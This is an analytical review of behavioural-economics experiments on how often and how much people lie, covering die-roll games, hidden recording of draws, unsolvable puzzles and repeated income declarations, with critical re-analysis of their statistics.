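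The 661 students with usable results averaged 168 points, so they took about a fifth of the extra money they could have gained by lying. The standard deviation of their totals was 21 points. If every student had claimed a 6 one time in five, whatever they rolled, the average would have been the same but the standard deviation only about 12. As in Denmark, some students clearly cheated much more than others.

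Thirty-four per cent of the students had totals that an honest person would reach at most one time in a hundred. This figure misses most people who cheated less. Someone who turned two 1s into 6s would gain ten points, but would reach such a total less than one time in ten.

Hanna and Wang's data put an upper limit on the share of students who were completely honest, though they do not estimate that share themselves. Comparing the two experiments, Barfort and colleagues found that 89 per cent of the Indian students had totals above the median expected from honest reporting. Half of all honest students would fall below that median, but only 11 per cent of the group did, so at most about 22 per cent can have been honest on all 42 rolls. At the other extreme, only two students reported a 6 every time.

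That is far fewer than the 143 Danish students who claimed every prize. Fear of reporting an unbelievable total can't fully explain the difference, since 40 correct guesses in a row are about as unlikely as 42 sixes. The Danish students could hold back only by lying less often, whereas the Indian students could also report a 4 or a 5 instead of a 6. The Indian students were also writing on paper in a room with other people, while the Danish students had to lie only about a thought.

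Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses, whom they interviewed at work and paid in sweets because they could not give them cash. The nurses' mean and median were both 152 points, and 9.4 per cent had totals above the 99th percentile for honest reporting. If only that 9.4 per cent had cheated, the median would have been about 148 or 149, so many other nurses seem to have added a few points too. Small-scale cheating by many people describes the nurses better than it describes the Danish students, though the nurses also had less reason to cheat on a large scale because the reward was only sweets.

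In an earlier study, inspectors had made unannounced visits to the nurses' health centres over about two years. Nurses whose dice totals were above the group's median were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be absent without permission. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the dice totals measure a tendency that lasts longer than one session. Luck in the dice would tend to make the connection look weaker than it is.

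Individual lies still can't be identified. The median student in Bangalore reported 164 points, 17 more than the expected total for honest reporting. That student might have added one point to each of 17 rolls, or reported three or four 1s as 6s and the rest truthfully.

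## Experiments in which participants know their lies can be checked

Researchers can identify individual lies if a computer makes the random draw and records it. *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018) reports a set of experiments with 916 participants, part of which used this method. Each person drew one of ten equally likely outcomes, worth 1 to 10 euros, and received the value of the outcome they reported. In this kind of game, called an observed game, the experimenters can compare each report with the true outcome, and participants can work out that this is possible.

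### The mixture behind an average of 7.02 euros

In the main version, called Numbers, 390 people drew a number from 1 to 10 and earned that many euros for the number they reported. Their reports averaged 7.02. Honest reports would average about 5.5, so the group took roughly a third of the extra money it could have gained by lying. The average would have been 6.4 if everyone had added one to their number, up to the maximum of 10, and 7.2 if everyone had added two. So an average of 7.02 could easily come from a group in which everyone cheats a little.

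The recorded draws rule out the possibility that most participants cheated a little. About 74 per cent told the truth, 18 per cent falsely claimed the maximum of 10, and 8 per cent (33 people) told a partial lie. If the draws averaged 5.5, the average lie gained nearly 6 euros.

Two other versions changed what participants had to report. Numbers Mixed matched the numbers to the payoffs out of order, and Words replaced the numbers with words.

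| Version | Told the truth | Maximal lie | Partial lie | Share of liars who claimed the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 74% | 18% | 8% | 68% |
| Numbers Mixed | 73% | 22% | 5% | 80% |
| Words | 67% | 30% | 3% | 91% |

In the Numbers version, someone who draws a 6 and reports a 7 may feel that they have almost told the truth. With words, a report that pays slightly more is no closer to the truth than the one that pays the most, which may be why fewer people stopped short of the maximum. But the differences in partial lying are small, and fewer people took part in the other two versions.

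### Truthful people with little to gain

The 74 per cent includes people who had little or no reason to lie. About one in ten would have drawn a 10 and had nothing to gain. Those who drew a 9 could gain only one euro, and 5 per cent of them lied. Among those who drew a 1 and could gain up to nine euros, 47 per cent lied. Each number would have come up about 39 times, so roughly two people lied after drawing a 9 and eighteen after drawing a 1. The 47 per cent has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, but the gap between the two groups is far too large to be due to chance.

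This pattern would arise if lying bothered each person by a fixed amount, however big the lie, and that amount varied from person to person. Someone who minds lying as much as losing 4.50 euros would claim 10 after drawing anything from 1 to 5, and tell the truth after a 6 or higher. They would never tell a partial lie, because it would bother them just as much as claiming 10 and pay less.

On this theory, about 5 per cent of people would lie for one euro and about 53 per cent would not lie even for nine. The other 42 per cent would be honest after some draws and claim the maximum after others. The theory does not explain the 33 partial lies. Each participant reported only once, so nobody can confirm that the same person would switch from honesty to lying as their draws got worse.

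The records can also be used to test the Zurich method, which estimates everyone's honesty from the people who drew the lowest payoff. If everyone in Numbers who could gain by lying had lied as often as the people who drew a 1, 42 per cent of participants would have lied, but 26 per cent did. If the method overstates lying by the same proportion in die-roll tasks, Gerlach and colleagues' estimate of 52 per cent liars would fall to about a third. This is a rough guide, because people may respond differently to a bad roll when nobody else can see it.

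### The argument against the self-image account

Most liars in Numbers claimed the maximum, and people lied most often when they could gain the most. Gneezy and colleagues conclude that their results count against the account in which people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, since most lies would then be small. The 8 per cent who told partial lies did not necessarily cheat a little, because reporting a 9 after drawing a 1 is also a partial lie.

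People who lie know it whether or not anyone else can find out. If concern for their self-image keeps their lies small when nobody can check, it should also keep them small when the experimenter can. This argument holds if the same people lie in both settings, but they may not.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people playing in private, 50 add a euro or two, 20 claim the maximum and 30 are honest. If the experimenters can see the draws, a small lie exposes someone as a liar just as a large one does, but earns much less. The 50 who cheat a little might therefore all report honestly, while the 20 who don't care what the experimenters think still claim the maximum. The experimenters would then record 80 honest people and 20 maximal liars, even though half of the group cheats a little in private.

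In Gneezy and colleagues' model, people weigh the money against their aversion to lying and their concern for their social identity, meaning how honest they look to others. When the experimenter can see the draw, looking honest depends only on whether the person lied. When the draw is private, it depends on how likely the report is to seem honest, so claiming 9 may be better than claiming 10.

### The same game in private

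Gneezy and colleagues also ran an unobserved version, in which participants drew pieces of paper. The average report was 7.81 euros, so people took about half of the extra money they could have gained by lying, compared with a third in the observed game. The estimated share of partial liars rose from 8 to 12 per cent.

Partial lying alone is unlikely to explain the higher average. A partial lie can gain at most eight euros, so another 4 per cent of people telling such lies would add at most about 30 cents to the average, but the difference was 79 cents. Unless partial lies were also much larger in private, most of the remaining difference probably comes from additional maximal lies, though luck in the draws may account for some of it.

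The 12 per cent figure for partial liars is an estimate for the group, because nobody recorded what each person drew. The overall share of liars is even less certain. About 40 per cent of people lied in private if the average lie gained as much as in the observed game, and about 58 per cent did if it gained four euros. If the 12 per cent estimate is right, maximal liars would make up 28 per cent of the group in the first case and 46 per cent in the second.

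Partial lying may also have been more common than 12 per cent. As in the Zurich task, people who add a fixed amount to their draws create no surplus at any number below the maximum, so a method that relies on surpluses would miss the kind of cheating that the self-image account predicts. But small additions can't explain the whole result, because everyone would have had to add almost three to bring the average to 7.81.

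The share of partial liars also depends on the odds of drawing the top number. In another private version, where those odds were only 1 per cent, the estimated share rose to 33 per cent. Suppose that 20 people in every 100 falsely claim the top number. If ten others really drew it, a third of the claims are true, but if only one other person did, fewer than one in twenty are. When the top number is so rare, a liar who wants to be believed has a good reason to claim a slightly lower one.

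Abeler and colleagues found a related effect in a private game with only two payoffs, £4 and £10. About 39 per cent of the people who drew £4 lied when a tenth of the chips in the envelope were worth £10, and about 67 per cent lied when six tenths were. The game allowed no partial lies, so making a report of £10 more believable increased the share of these people who lied. From their experiments and the earlier literature, they conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

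### Telling participants that the computer stores the draw

Gneezy and colleagues' instructions did not mention that the experimenters could look up the draws. Crede and von Bieberstein argue in *Reputation and lying aversion in the die roll paradigm* that some participants may have been unsure whether anyone could or would check, or may have persuaded themselves that nobody could. These participants would have behaved as if their draws were private, so the results for Numbers would combine their reports with those of people who felt observed.

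Crede and von Bieberstein tried to remove this uncertainty in an experiment at the University of Paderborn in December 2017. They used the Zurich payoffs, in euros. Fifty-six people rolled a real die in private. Another 84 rolled a digital die on a computer, after reading that the computer would store the result but nobody would verify it for the payment procedure.

In the private group, 36 per cent claimed 5 euros and 25 per cent claimed 4, much as in Zurich. But 16 per cent reported 0, compared with 6 per cent in Zurich. By the Zurich formulas, 96 per cent of the group would be honest and 23 per cent would be maximal liars. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent, which shows how unreliable the formulas are with so few people.

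Of the 84 people with the digital die, 78 correctly reported their first roll. Three reported too much. One of them claimed 5 euros after rolling a 2, and the other two, who had rolled a 1, claimed 2 and 3 euros. Three others reported too little, but two of them had entered their second roll, probably by mistake. At most 4 per cent of participants lied to gain money, compared with 26 per cent in Numbers.

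This is close to what Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's model predicts. In that model, people who mind a euro of suspected cheating more than they enjoy gaining a euro may still lie in private, because suspicion is spread over everyone who makes a high report. They tell the truth if the experimenter can see the true roll, because all the suspicion would then fall on the liar. The sensitivity to suspicion that best matches the Zurich reports is well above the level needed to make people tell the truth when the roll is visible.

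Crede and von Bieberstein's experiment is weaker evidence about why Gneezy and colleagues found so many more liars. Crede and von Bieberstein replaced the real die with a digital one and also told people that the computer would store the result. No group used the digital die without being told this. The maximum payoff was also half as large as in Numbers, and the participants came from a different student population. The statement about storage may account for most of the difference, but a direct test would have to vary only that statement.

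The experiment also cannot show what participants were afraid of. Crede and von Bieberstein acknowledge that participants might have disliked being seen as liars, but might also have worried about losing their payment or being excluded from future experiments.

### Anonymous reports and private thoughts

Fries, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Observability and lying*, varied how much the experimenter could observe of both the draw and the report. People cheated less when the draw was more observable, but making reports more anonymous did not change the average report. The second result suggests that fear of personal consequences is not the main reason for honesty in observed games, because people with that fear should lie more when nobody can connect a report to them.

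In Abeler and colleagues' observed game, the experimenters could tell whether a report was a lie but couldn't link it to a named person. According to Crede and von Bieberstein, partial lying disappeared in that game, while some maximal lying remained. People may therefore avoid a visible lie even when the experimenters won't know who told it. Fries and colleagues' evidence is less conclusive about the mixture because it concerns only the average report.

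Their finding that people lie less when the draw is observable supports the objection to treating observed games as a guide to private behaviour. The people who become honest under observation may not be a random selection of liars, so the share of liars who claim the maximum in private may differ from the 68 per cent who did so in Numbers. Gneezy and Kajackaite worked on both papers, so the two are not fully independent, but the experiments at Paderborn and those by Abeler and colleagues found the same effect.

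Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, confirmed that raising the stakes did not increase lying in a standard cheating game. They then used a "mind" game, in which people lie only about a thought, as in the Danish study, and so cannot be exposed. People lied more in this game, and more still as the stakes rose. The theory of fixed lying costs would predict this increase, since a larger prize outweighs the discomfort of lying for more people. The result also suggests that some of the honesty in ordinary die-roll experiments, even those with private rolls, comes from a worry that somebody might find out.

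The choice of game can also affect research on how to reduce cheating. *Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments* compares an online game in which the draw appears on the participant's screen with one in which participants first choose a colour in their minds. Researchers can check the on-screen draw, which reduces lying so much that experiments using it are more likely to find no significant difference between treatments. A researcher testing a reminder to be honest might wrongly conclude that it doesn't work, because the people it could have influenced were already telling the truth.

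## Experiments that record the truth without the participants' knowledge

Researchers can avoid this problem by recording the draw without telling participants. People believe the outcome is private, so they should be no more honest than in the Zurich task, but the researchers can compare each report with the truth. Some teams have used a website they secretly ran or a die containing a transmitter. Another team gave participants puzzles that had no solution, so any claim to have solved one was false.

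### A coin toss on a website that kept records

*Cheaters, Liars, or Both?* (Pascual-Ezama, Prelec and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that used a website for flipping coins and rolling dice. In the coin experiment, students sat alone in closed cabins and read their instructions on a computer. They had to flip a virtual coin once and type in the result. Everyone received $1, plus another $5 if they reported white.

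The students used their own phones and could choose the suggested website or any similar one, which made the toss seem private. They did not know that the researchers had built the suggested site and that it logged the result and time of every toss. The students started at three-minute intervals, so the researchers could match each toss to a person. A second group followed the same instructions online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs.

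| What participants did | Laboratory (93 people) | Online (85 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Won the toss and reported it | 44% | 49% |
| Lost and reported it | 22% | 19% |
| Lost, tossed again until they won, and reported a win | 10% | 3.5% |
| Lost and reported a win | 13% | 3.5% |
| Never tossed and reported a win | 11% | 25% |

In both groups, about a third of participants claimed a prize they had not won under the rules. The three ways of cheating were about equally common in the laboratory, but most of the online cheaters never tossed the coin.

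People who tossed again could tell themselves that they really had got white. Pascual-Ezama and colleagues suggest that ignoring an instruction harms a person's self-image less than saying something false for money. They also suggest that people who tossed once and then lied may have hoped to win without lying, or may have expected to be honest and changed their minds when they lost.

The researchers also calculated the share of honest people after leaving out those who won their first toss, which was 41 per cent in the laboratory and 37 per cent online. These figures are too low because the calculation still includes everyone who never tossed, about half of whom would have won. Counting only half of the people who never tossed gives about 45 per cent in the laboratory and 49 per cent online.

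In the online records, about 42 of the roughly 64 people who tossed the coin on the researchers' site won on what the researchers counted as their first toss. Luck alone would produce at least that many wins only about one time in a hundred. If the matching sometimes missed a losing first toss, some of these winners had tossed more than once.

### Partial and maximal lies with a die

The second experiment made partial lies possible. New participants rolled a virtual die on the same website, with the Zurich payoffs in dollars.

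| What participants did | Laboratory (81 people) | Online (91 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rolled once and told the truth | 65% | 62% |
| Rolled again and reported less than 5 | 4% | 2% |
| Rolled again until they got a 5 | 10% | 4% |
| Misreported their roll as less than 5 | 10% | 9% |
| Misreported their roll as 5 | 5% | 2% |
| Never rolled and reported less than 5 | 0% | 12% |
| Never rolled and reported 5 | 6% | 9% |

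If all of these false claims count as lies, about 60 per cent of the liars in the laboratory and 40 per cent of those online claimed the maximum. Across the two groups, partial and maximal lies were about equally common.

The balance between partial and maximal liars depends on whether re-rolling counts as lying. Of the roughly 22 people who misreported a roll without re-rolling, about 16 told partial lies. Of the roughly 17 who re-rolled, about 12 kept going until they got a 5, which takes six more rolls on average. Some people were apparently willing to take the full prize only if they had seen a 5 on the screen.

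These records also provide another test of the Zurich method. About eight people in each group reported the outcome that paid nothing, so the formula would put the honest share at 59 per cent in the laboratory and 53 per cent online. The records show that, among those who did not roll a 5, 64 per cent were honest in the laboratory and 57 per cent online. The formula slightly underestimated the honest share in both groups, but an estimate based on eight people could easily have been further off. It also underestimated the honest share in the observed game, by a wider margin.

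Partial lies made up a larger share of lies here than in Gneezy and colleagues' observed game, where 32 per cent of liars claimed less than the maximum. That fits the objection that being observed discourages partial liars in particular. But the two experiments also differed in their participants and payoffs, and nobody in the observed game could draw again.

### People missing from the records

Participants could choose another website, which made the toss seem private but left gaps in the data. When someone did not appear in the log, Pascual-Ezama and colleagues had to infer what that person had done from how quickly they reported. They classified people who claimed the prize within five seconds of receiving the instructions as never having tossed, because nobody could open another site and flip a coin in that time. They dropped the 16 people in the laboratory coin experiment and the 12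 in the online one who took longer.

This rule excludes slow cheats as well as honest people who used another site. For example, it would exclude someone who waited ten seconds and then claimed white without tossing. If everyone the researchers dropped had done this, the share who never tossed would rise from 11 to 24 per cent in the laboratory and from 25 to 34 per cent online. If they had all tossed a coin elsewhere, the shares would fall to 9 and 22 per cent.

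A very fast answer might also come from someone who clicked without reading the instructions. Carelessness does not explain the coin results, because everyone in the never-tossed group reported white, and careless people would have reported black about half the time. Carelessness could explain some of the partial lies in the online die experiment, where just over half of the people who never rolled reported less than 5. But nearly half of the people who never rolled reported 5, far more than random clicking would produce.

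In the die experiment, Pascual-Ezama and colleagues describe the 22 people they excluded as having answered in under five seconds, but they use the same cutoff to identify people who never rolled. That description is probably a mistake, but if it is accurate, they excluded some of the most dishonest participants.

A larger follow-up shows how much such exclusions could matter. In *Gender Differences in Individual Dishonesty Profiles* (2021), Muñoz García, Gil-Gómez de Liaño and Pascual-Ezama recruited 2,452 people online for the same die task, with a top prize of 50 cents. They removed 126 who had not completed the task correctly, then 29 who had reported less than they rolled and 295 who had not used the researchers' website.

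Among the 2,002 people who remained, about 41 per cent were dishonest, and about half of those claimed the maximum. Muñoz García and colleagues argue that the 295 people who had not used the website reported a similar distribution of outcomes, which would rule out a selection effect. But they also note that this group claimed the top prize unusually often and may have been more dishonest. None of the 295 seems to have reported the outcome that paid nothing, although about 49 would have if all had been honest. A third of them took less than 30 seconds, which leaves little time to find another website or a real die.

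If all 295 had cheated, the dishonest share would be 48 per cent instead of 41. If none of them had rolled, the share of people who never rolled would rise from about 17 to 28 per cent. It is harder to estimate how the balance between partial and maximal lies would change, because some of those who claimed a 5 may have rolled a 5 elsewhere.

The exclusions also affect the comparison between men and women. Leaving aside people who rolled a 5, 52 per cent of the men in the final sample were dishonest, compared with 41 per cent of the women. Dishonest men and women claimed the maximum about equally often (53 and 50 per cent). Men were more likely to report without rolling, and 212 of the 324 people excluded were men. If many of them had skipped the roll, the true difference in how often men and women cheat was larger than the published one.

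### Milk sellers and a hidden transmitter

In *Shades of Dishonesty and Cheating in Informal Milk Markets in India*, Kröll and Rustagi avoided the problem of other websites by handing participants a die. Their participants were men who keep buffaloes in and around Delhi and sell the milk directly to customers. Each rolled the die 40 times in private and received two rupees for every point he reported, so he could earn between 80 and 480 rupees. The die sent each result by Bluetooth to a smartphone that one of the researchers had hidden.

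Rustagi and Kroell (2022) explain in *Measuring Honesty and Explaining Adulteration in Naturally Occurring Markets* that the instructions did not mention the transmitter but also did not promise that nobody would observe the rolls.

Of the 72 milk sellers in the final sample, 36 never reported a recorded roll as higher than it was. Another 27, whom Kröll and Rustagi call weakly dishonest, exaggerated about four rolls on average. The remaining nine, whom they call strongly dishonest, exaggerated about 17. Among those who exaggerated, the totals ranged from one roll to 27, so nobody lied at every opportunity.

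Half of the sellers were honest or nearly so, and one in eight lied on a large scale. "Cheats a little" reasonably describes many of the remaining 27, but they made up only three eighths of the group. Exaggerated rolls added about two points on average. A seller who always claimed a 6 when lying, and lied equally often after each lower number, would add an average of three, which suggests that many of the lies were partial.

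The researchers could also check how well the sellers' reports alone would have identified the dishonest men. Hanna and Wang's threshold, which only one honest person in a hundred would cross, would have identified just the nine strongly dishonest sellers and missed the other 27 dishonest men. A looser threshold of one in twenty would have caught three more of them but wrongly identified four honest men as dishonest.

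The Bluetooth die failed to transmit about 10 per cent of the rolls, so a seller who lied only once could have passed as honest. But a seller who lied four times would almost certainly have been caught at least once.

A hidden transmitter also works only if nobody suspects it. Rustagi and Kroell tested this in a separate experiment by giving half of the participants the Bluetooth die and the other half an ordinary one. Participants reported an average total of 153.5 points with the Bluetooth die and 158.9 with the ordinary one, compared with 140 expected from honest reporting. The difference between the two groups is not statistically significant, so there is no clear evidence that the Bluetooth die made people suspicious. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that people cheated noticeably less with it.

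A month after the main experiment, assistants posing as customers bought milk from the same sellers. On average, 18 per cent of it was added water. After adjusting for differences between sellers and neighbourhoods, Kröll and Rustagi found that weakly dishonest sellers added about 3 percentage points more water than honest ones, and strongly dishonest sellers added nearly 10 points more. So the three groups also differed outside the game. But very few of the 72 sellers sold milk without added water, so most of the men who were honest about the die were not entirely honest with their customers.

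### Puzzles that nobody could solve

Researchers don't need a hidden record if they already know the honest answer. Kaushik, Singh and Chakravarty (2022), in *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty*, gave 284 college students in and around Delhi five minutes to attempt ten puzzles, including several mazes. None of the puzzles had a solution, so the only honest score was zero. The researchers found no sign that any student had realised this. They regard not telling the students as withholding information rather than lying, and they explained the purpose of the study afterwards.

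Of the 282 students who reported a score, 155 (55 per cent) claimed to have solved at least one puzzle. About 76 per cent of these liars claimed one to three, and fewer than 5 per cent claimed more than five. The highest claim was nine, so nobody told a maximal lie.

These results fall slightly short of showing that most people cheat a little. About 42 per cent of all the students claimed between one and three puzzles, fewer than the 45 per cent who honestly reported zero.

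The totals also combine four different conditions. All students received 250 rupees for taking part, and half earned another 50 rupees for every puzzle they claimed to have solved. Some students shredded their puzzle sheets before reporting a score, which removed any risk of detection. The others handed in their sheets, which the researchers could later compare with the reports, although only anonymous numbers identified the students.

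| Condition | Could the researchers check the sheet? | Students who lied | Average claim by those who lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid per puzzle, sheet shredded | No | 59% | 2.4 |
| Paid per puzzle, sheet handed in | Yes | 37% | 1.8 |
| Not paid per puzzle, sheet shredded | No | 63% | 2.5 |
| Not paid per puzzle, sheet handed in | Yes | 58% | 2.7 |

In the condition most like a private die roll, students earned money for their claims and shredded the evidence. They took about 14 per cent of the extra money on offer, close to the 17 per cent that Gerlach and colleagues found across matrix experiments. Of these students, 59 per cent lied, and those who lied claimed an average of only 2.4 puzzles out of ten.

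Students with no financial reason to lie did so at least as often as those who had one. Their false scores did not increase anyone's payment, so they were not partial lies in the sense that applies to the die task. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy appearing intelligent, even if only to themselves.

Honest mistakes are an unlikely explanation. It is easy to see whether a line reaches the end of a maze. When the researchers checked the students' sheets, they also found that people who claimed to have solved puzzles had come nowhere near a solution.

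Among students who were paid for each puzzle, lying was much less common when they had to hand in their sheets. The risk of detection may have caused this difference, but differences between the colleges could also have contributed, because the researchers had students at four colleges hand in their sheets and students at the other six shred them. The comparison between paid and unpaid students is more reliable because the researchers randomly chose which students to pay within each college.

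### Matrices that researchers checked afterwards

Friesen and Gangadharan (2012), in *Individual level evidence of dishonesty and the gender effect*, also measured each person's dishonesty in a performance task. According to Kaushik and colleagues, students at an Australian university solved the number matrices that Mazar, Amir and Ariely had used and reported their own scores. The researchers collected the worksheets and checked them later. Handing in a worksheet carries some risk of detection, so participants had less privacy than people who rolled a die alone.

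About a third of the participants cheated, and about a quarter of those took the maximum, so roughly one participant in twelve was a maximal liar. Nobody in Delhi took the maximum, although the share of liars was similar among the paid students who handed in their sheets. Friesen and Gangadharan found that men were more likely to cheat than women and also cheated by more. In the online die experiment, men also cheated more often but were not noticeably more likely to claim the maximum.

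How participants were paid may explain some of the maximal lies in the Australian experiment. They began with the full amount and had to return whatever they had not earned. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that people were reluctant to give up money they already had, and cite other experiments in which people cheated more to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Starting with the full payment may also have made the maximal lie the easiest, because participants only had to keep everything. But the two experiments also differed in country and kind of puzzle, so the comparison cannot show that paying in advance was the cause.

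### Small lies about performance and larger lies about luck

Few of these liars claimed the maximum in performance tasks, but many did in games of chance.

| Experiment | People who lied | Liars who claimed the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, observed game (Gneezy and colleagues) | 26% | 68% |
| Die on a website, laboratory (Pascual-Ezama and colleagues) | 35% | about 60% |
| Die on a website, online (Pascual-Ezama and colleagues) | 38% | about 40% |
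| Die on a website, 2021 follow-up (Muñoz García and colleagues) | 41% | about 50% |
| Matrices, checked later (Friesen and Gangadharan) | about 33% | about 25% |
| Unsolvable puzzles, all conditions (Kaushik and colleagues) | 55% | 0% |

Kaushik and colleagues cite an experiment by Tzini and Jain in which about 85 per cent of people cheated on a quiz adapted from online IQ tests, though on average they cheated far less than they could have.

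Some of the contrast comes from the scales. Suppose people add three to their true result, or claim the maximum if it is less than three away. With the Zurich payoffs, they would claim the maximum after rolling a 2, 3 or 4, so three fifths of their lies would be maximal. In the puzzle task, the same people would claim three solved puzzles, seven short of the maximum. They would look like maximal liars in one experiment and small-scale cheats in the other, even though they had behaved the same way in both.

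This cannot explain the results of the observed game, in which the average lie gained nearly six euros. Liars in that game really did exaggerate by much more than the students with the unsolvable puzzles.

They may have done so because a top draw is easy to believe, which may also be why lies are larger with dice than with matrices. A student who failed to solve any puzzles in five minutes will probably doubt that anyone could solve all ten. Shredding the sheet destroys the evidence but does not make a perfect score more believable. Yet a quarter of the liars in the Australian experiment took the maximum, even though perfect scores are rare in matrix tasks. Some people will therefore claim a score that is hard to believe, at least when they already have the money in their hands.

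People may also feel differently about lying about their ability. A student who nearly finished two mazes might feel they deserve credit for them, but could hardly feel that way about all ten. Someone who rolls a 1 can't similarly persuade themselves that they almost rolled a 5. Unpaid students reported false scores, which suggests that people care about ability for its own sake. But wanting to look clever doesn't by itself explain why the claims stayed so low, unless students also wanted to be believed.

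The risk of detection is a weaker explanation for the absence of maximal lies. It may have discouraged some paid students from lying at all, but even those who had shredded their sheets never claimed ten. Most liars in the observed game claimed the maximum despite that risk.

None of these experiments varied the kind of task while keeping the top claim equally believable. Researchers could do that by telling some students that one person in six solves all ten puzzles. If many liars then claimed ten, the restraint seen in the earlier experiments probably came from a wish to be believed. If they still claimed two or three, it would be more likely that people find it harder to tell big lies about their ability than about luck.

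## Whether individuals remain honest, partial or maximal liars over repeated decisions

Most of these experiments recorded one decision per person, so they cannot show whether someone who told a partial lie would do so again. People who returned to the Zurich die-roll task lied more on their second visit, but nobody could tell who had lied on the first. To find out, researchers need repeated decisions from the same people and a record of the truth each time.

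### Declaring earnings ten times

Duch, Laroze and Zakharov (2018), in *Once a liar always a liar?*, collected such records from 1,080 people at universities in the UK, Russia and Chile. In each of ten rounds, participants spent a minute adding two-digit numbers, usually for 150 units of experimental money per correct answer, and then declared how much they had earned. The computer deducted a fixed percentage of the declared amount, for most people 10, 20 or 30 per cent. It then pooled the deductions within each group of four and divided them among the members, usually equally. One randomly chosen round determined the payment.

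According to the instructions, there was no chance of a check. But this was still an observed game, because the computer had calculated everyone's earnings.

A typical participant in Oxford solved about 12 sums, worth £6. With a 10 per cent deduction, declaring the full £6 cost 60p, of which 15p came back as the participant's share of the pool, so declaring nothing gained the participant 45p. With a 30 per cent deduction, the gain was £1.35.

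In this game, a maximal lie means declaring none of the money, and a partial lie means declaring only some of it. Duch and colleagues called people consistent if they made the same kind of choice in at least eight of the ten rounds.

| | UK | Russia | Chile | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent maximal liars | 52.0% | 28.1% | 12.3% | 34.9% |
| Consistent partial liars | 13.8% | 41.4% | 25.0% | 23.6% |
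| Consistently honest | 13.8% | 7.0% | 39.3% | 19.5% |
| None of these | 20.4% | 23.5% | 23.4% | 22.0% |

People were much more consistent than they would have been by chance. *The moral cost of lying* (Duch, Laroze and Zakharov, 2020), a revised version of the paper, reports that 42 per cent of all declarations were maximal lies, 32 per cent were partial lies and 26 per cent were honest. If everyone had chosen afresh in each round with those probabilities, only about 2 per cent of people would have made the same kind of choice eight times or more, but 78 per cent did.

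The cut-off of eight rounds is arbitrary, but most people were also consistent under stricter cut-offs. About 71 per cent made the same kind of choice at least nine times, and 55 per cent did so every time. A stricter cut-off affects partial liars most, reducing their share from 23.6 to 13.8 per cent.

"Partial" is also a much broader category than the other two, because it covers everything from declaring 1 per cent of one's earnings to declaring 99 per cent. Consistent partial liars avoided the two extremes but often changed how much they declared. Those who declared part of their earnings in one round had a 24 per cent chance of declaring the same amount in the next, or 41 per cent if they had solved the same number of sums in both rounds.

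The averages in the revised paper imply that people who told a partial lie hid about 65 per cent of their earnings, so "cheats a little" is a poor description of most partial lying in this game.

### The argument from the deduction rates

Economists disagree about whether people fall into distinct types, such as honest and opportunistic, or vary continuously in their reluctance to lie. Duch and colleagues cite Hurkens and Kartik (2009) in favour of types and Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013) against them. Both papers treated lying as a yes-or-no choice, so they did not consider partial liars.

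Duch and colleagues begin with a model in which a person's discomfort grows smoothly with the share of earnings they hide. Each further pound hidden feels worse than the last. If *b* is the deduction rate, a person gains three quarters of *b* for each pound they hide, because a quarter of any deduction comes back to them through the pool. People hide money until the discomfort of hiding another pound exceeds that gain.

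Suppose hiding the first pound feels as bad to someone as losing 10p, and the discomfort rises steadily to 20p for the last pound. With a 10 per cent deduction, each hidden pound gains them only 7.5p, so they declare everything. With a 20 per cent deduction, the gain is 15p, so they hide half. At 30 per cent, it is 22.5p, so they hide everything.

If many people were like this, a higher deduction would produce more maximal lies and fewer honest declarations. The shares could stay the same only if nobody was close to switching categories, but then partial liars would hide more at higher rates, so the average partial lie would grow.

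Neither change appeared. In the revised analysis, people who faced a 30 per cent deduction told maximal lies 1.4 percentage points more often than people who faced 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about −4 to 7. When people lied partially, they hid almost exactly the same share of their earnings in both groups, with an interval for the difference of about 6 points either way. The results were much the same in the first round, before anyone learned what the rest of their group had declared.

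The 2018 paper proposes a threshold model instead. Each person can hide a certain share of their earnings without discomfort, but feels bad about hiding more. Someone with a threshold of 60 per cent who strongly dislikes exceeding it will hide 60 per cent whether the deduction is 10 or 30 per cent. Someone with the same dislike but a threshold of zero will be honest. People who hardly mind lying will hide everything. Since the share of maximal liars did not rise with the deduction, Duch and colleagues infer that most people's discomfort was either very low or very high.

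The threshold resembles the limit in Mazar, Amir and Ariely's self-image account. If that account is right about the partial liars here, many of them could hide more than half of their earnings and still think well of themselves.

### Where the argument is weak

The experiment tested only a narrow range of incentives. Suppose that 40 people in 100 don't mind lying at all, and that the discomfort of the other 60 is spread evenly between nothing and 50p for each pound hidden. Leaving partial liars aside, raising the deduction from 10 to 30 per cent would create 18 more maximal liars, and the experiment would almost certainly have detected them. If the discomfort ranged up to £2 instead, there would be only four or five more, which is within the margin of error. The data therefore fit a population in which many people have no objection to lying and the rest vary continuously in how much lying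 bothers them.

Higher deductions would have provided a better test, but only 44 people faced 40 per cent and only 24 faced 50 per cent, all 24 in one Oxford session. In their partial lies, those 24 hid about 17 percentage points more of their earnings than people facing 10 per cent did in theirs, as the model of smoothly growing discomfort predicts. One session is too little evidence to rely on, but the result points against the threshold model.

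The argument also assumes that discomfort depends on how much income a person hides, rather than on how much the lie gains them or costs others. In this game, tripling the deduction triples both the gain and the cost to others. If people feel three times as bad about keeping £1.35 from their group as about keeping 45p, their discomfort rises in proportion to the gain, and they will hide the same share of income at every rate. The flat results are therefore consistent with discomfort that grows smoothly with the size of the lie.

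Some participants may not have seen the decision as one about lying. Declaring income put money into a fund for the group, so a partial declaration could be a partial contribution. In Russia, people's choices depended strongly on what others in their group declared. A simulation based on the Russian data predicts that by the tenth round 62 per cent of people would declare nothing if the rest of their group always declared nothing, but only 11 per cent would if the others always declared everything. Most of those who switched from declaring nothing would become partial liars. In the UK, the predicted shares declaring nothing were 69 and 52 per cent, while in Chile the group made little difference. These predictions extend the data to extreme cases, but they suggest that many of the Russian maximal liars would have been partial liars in more honest groups.

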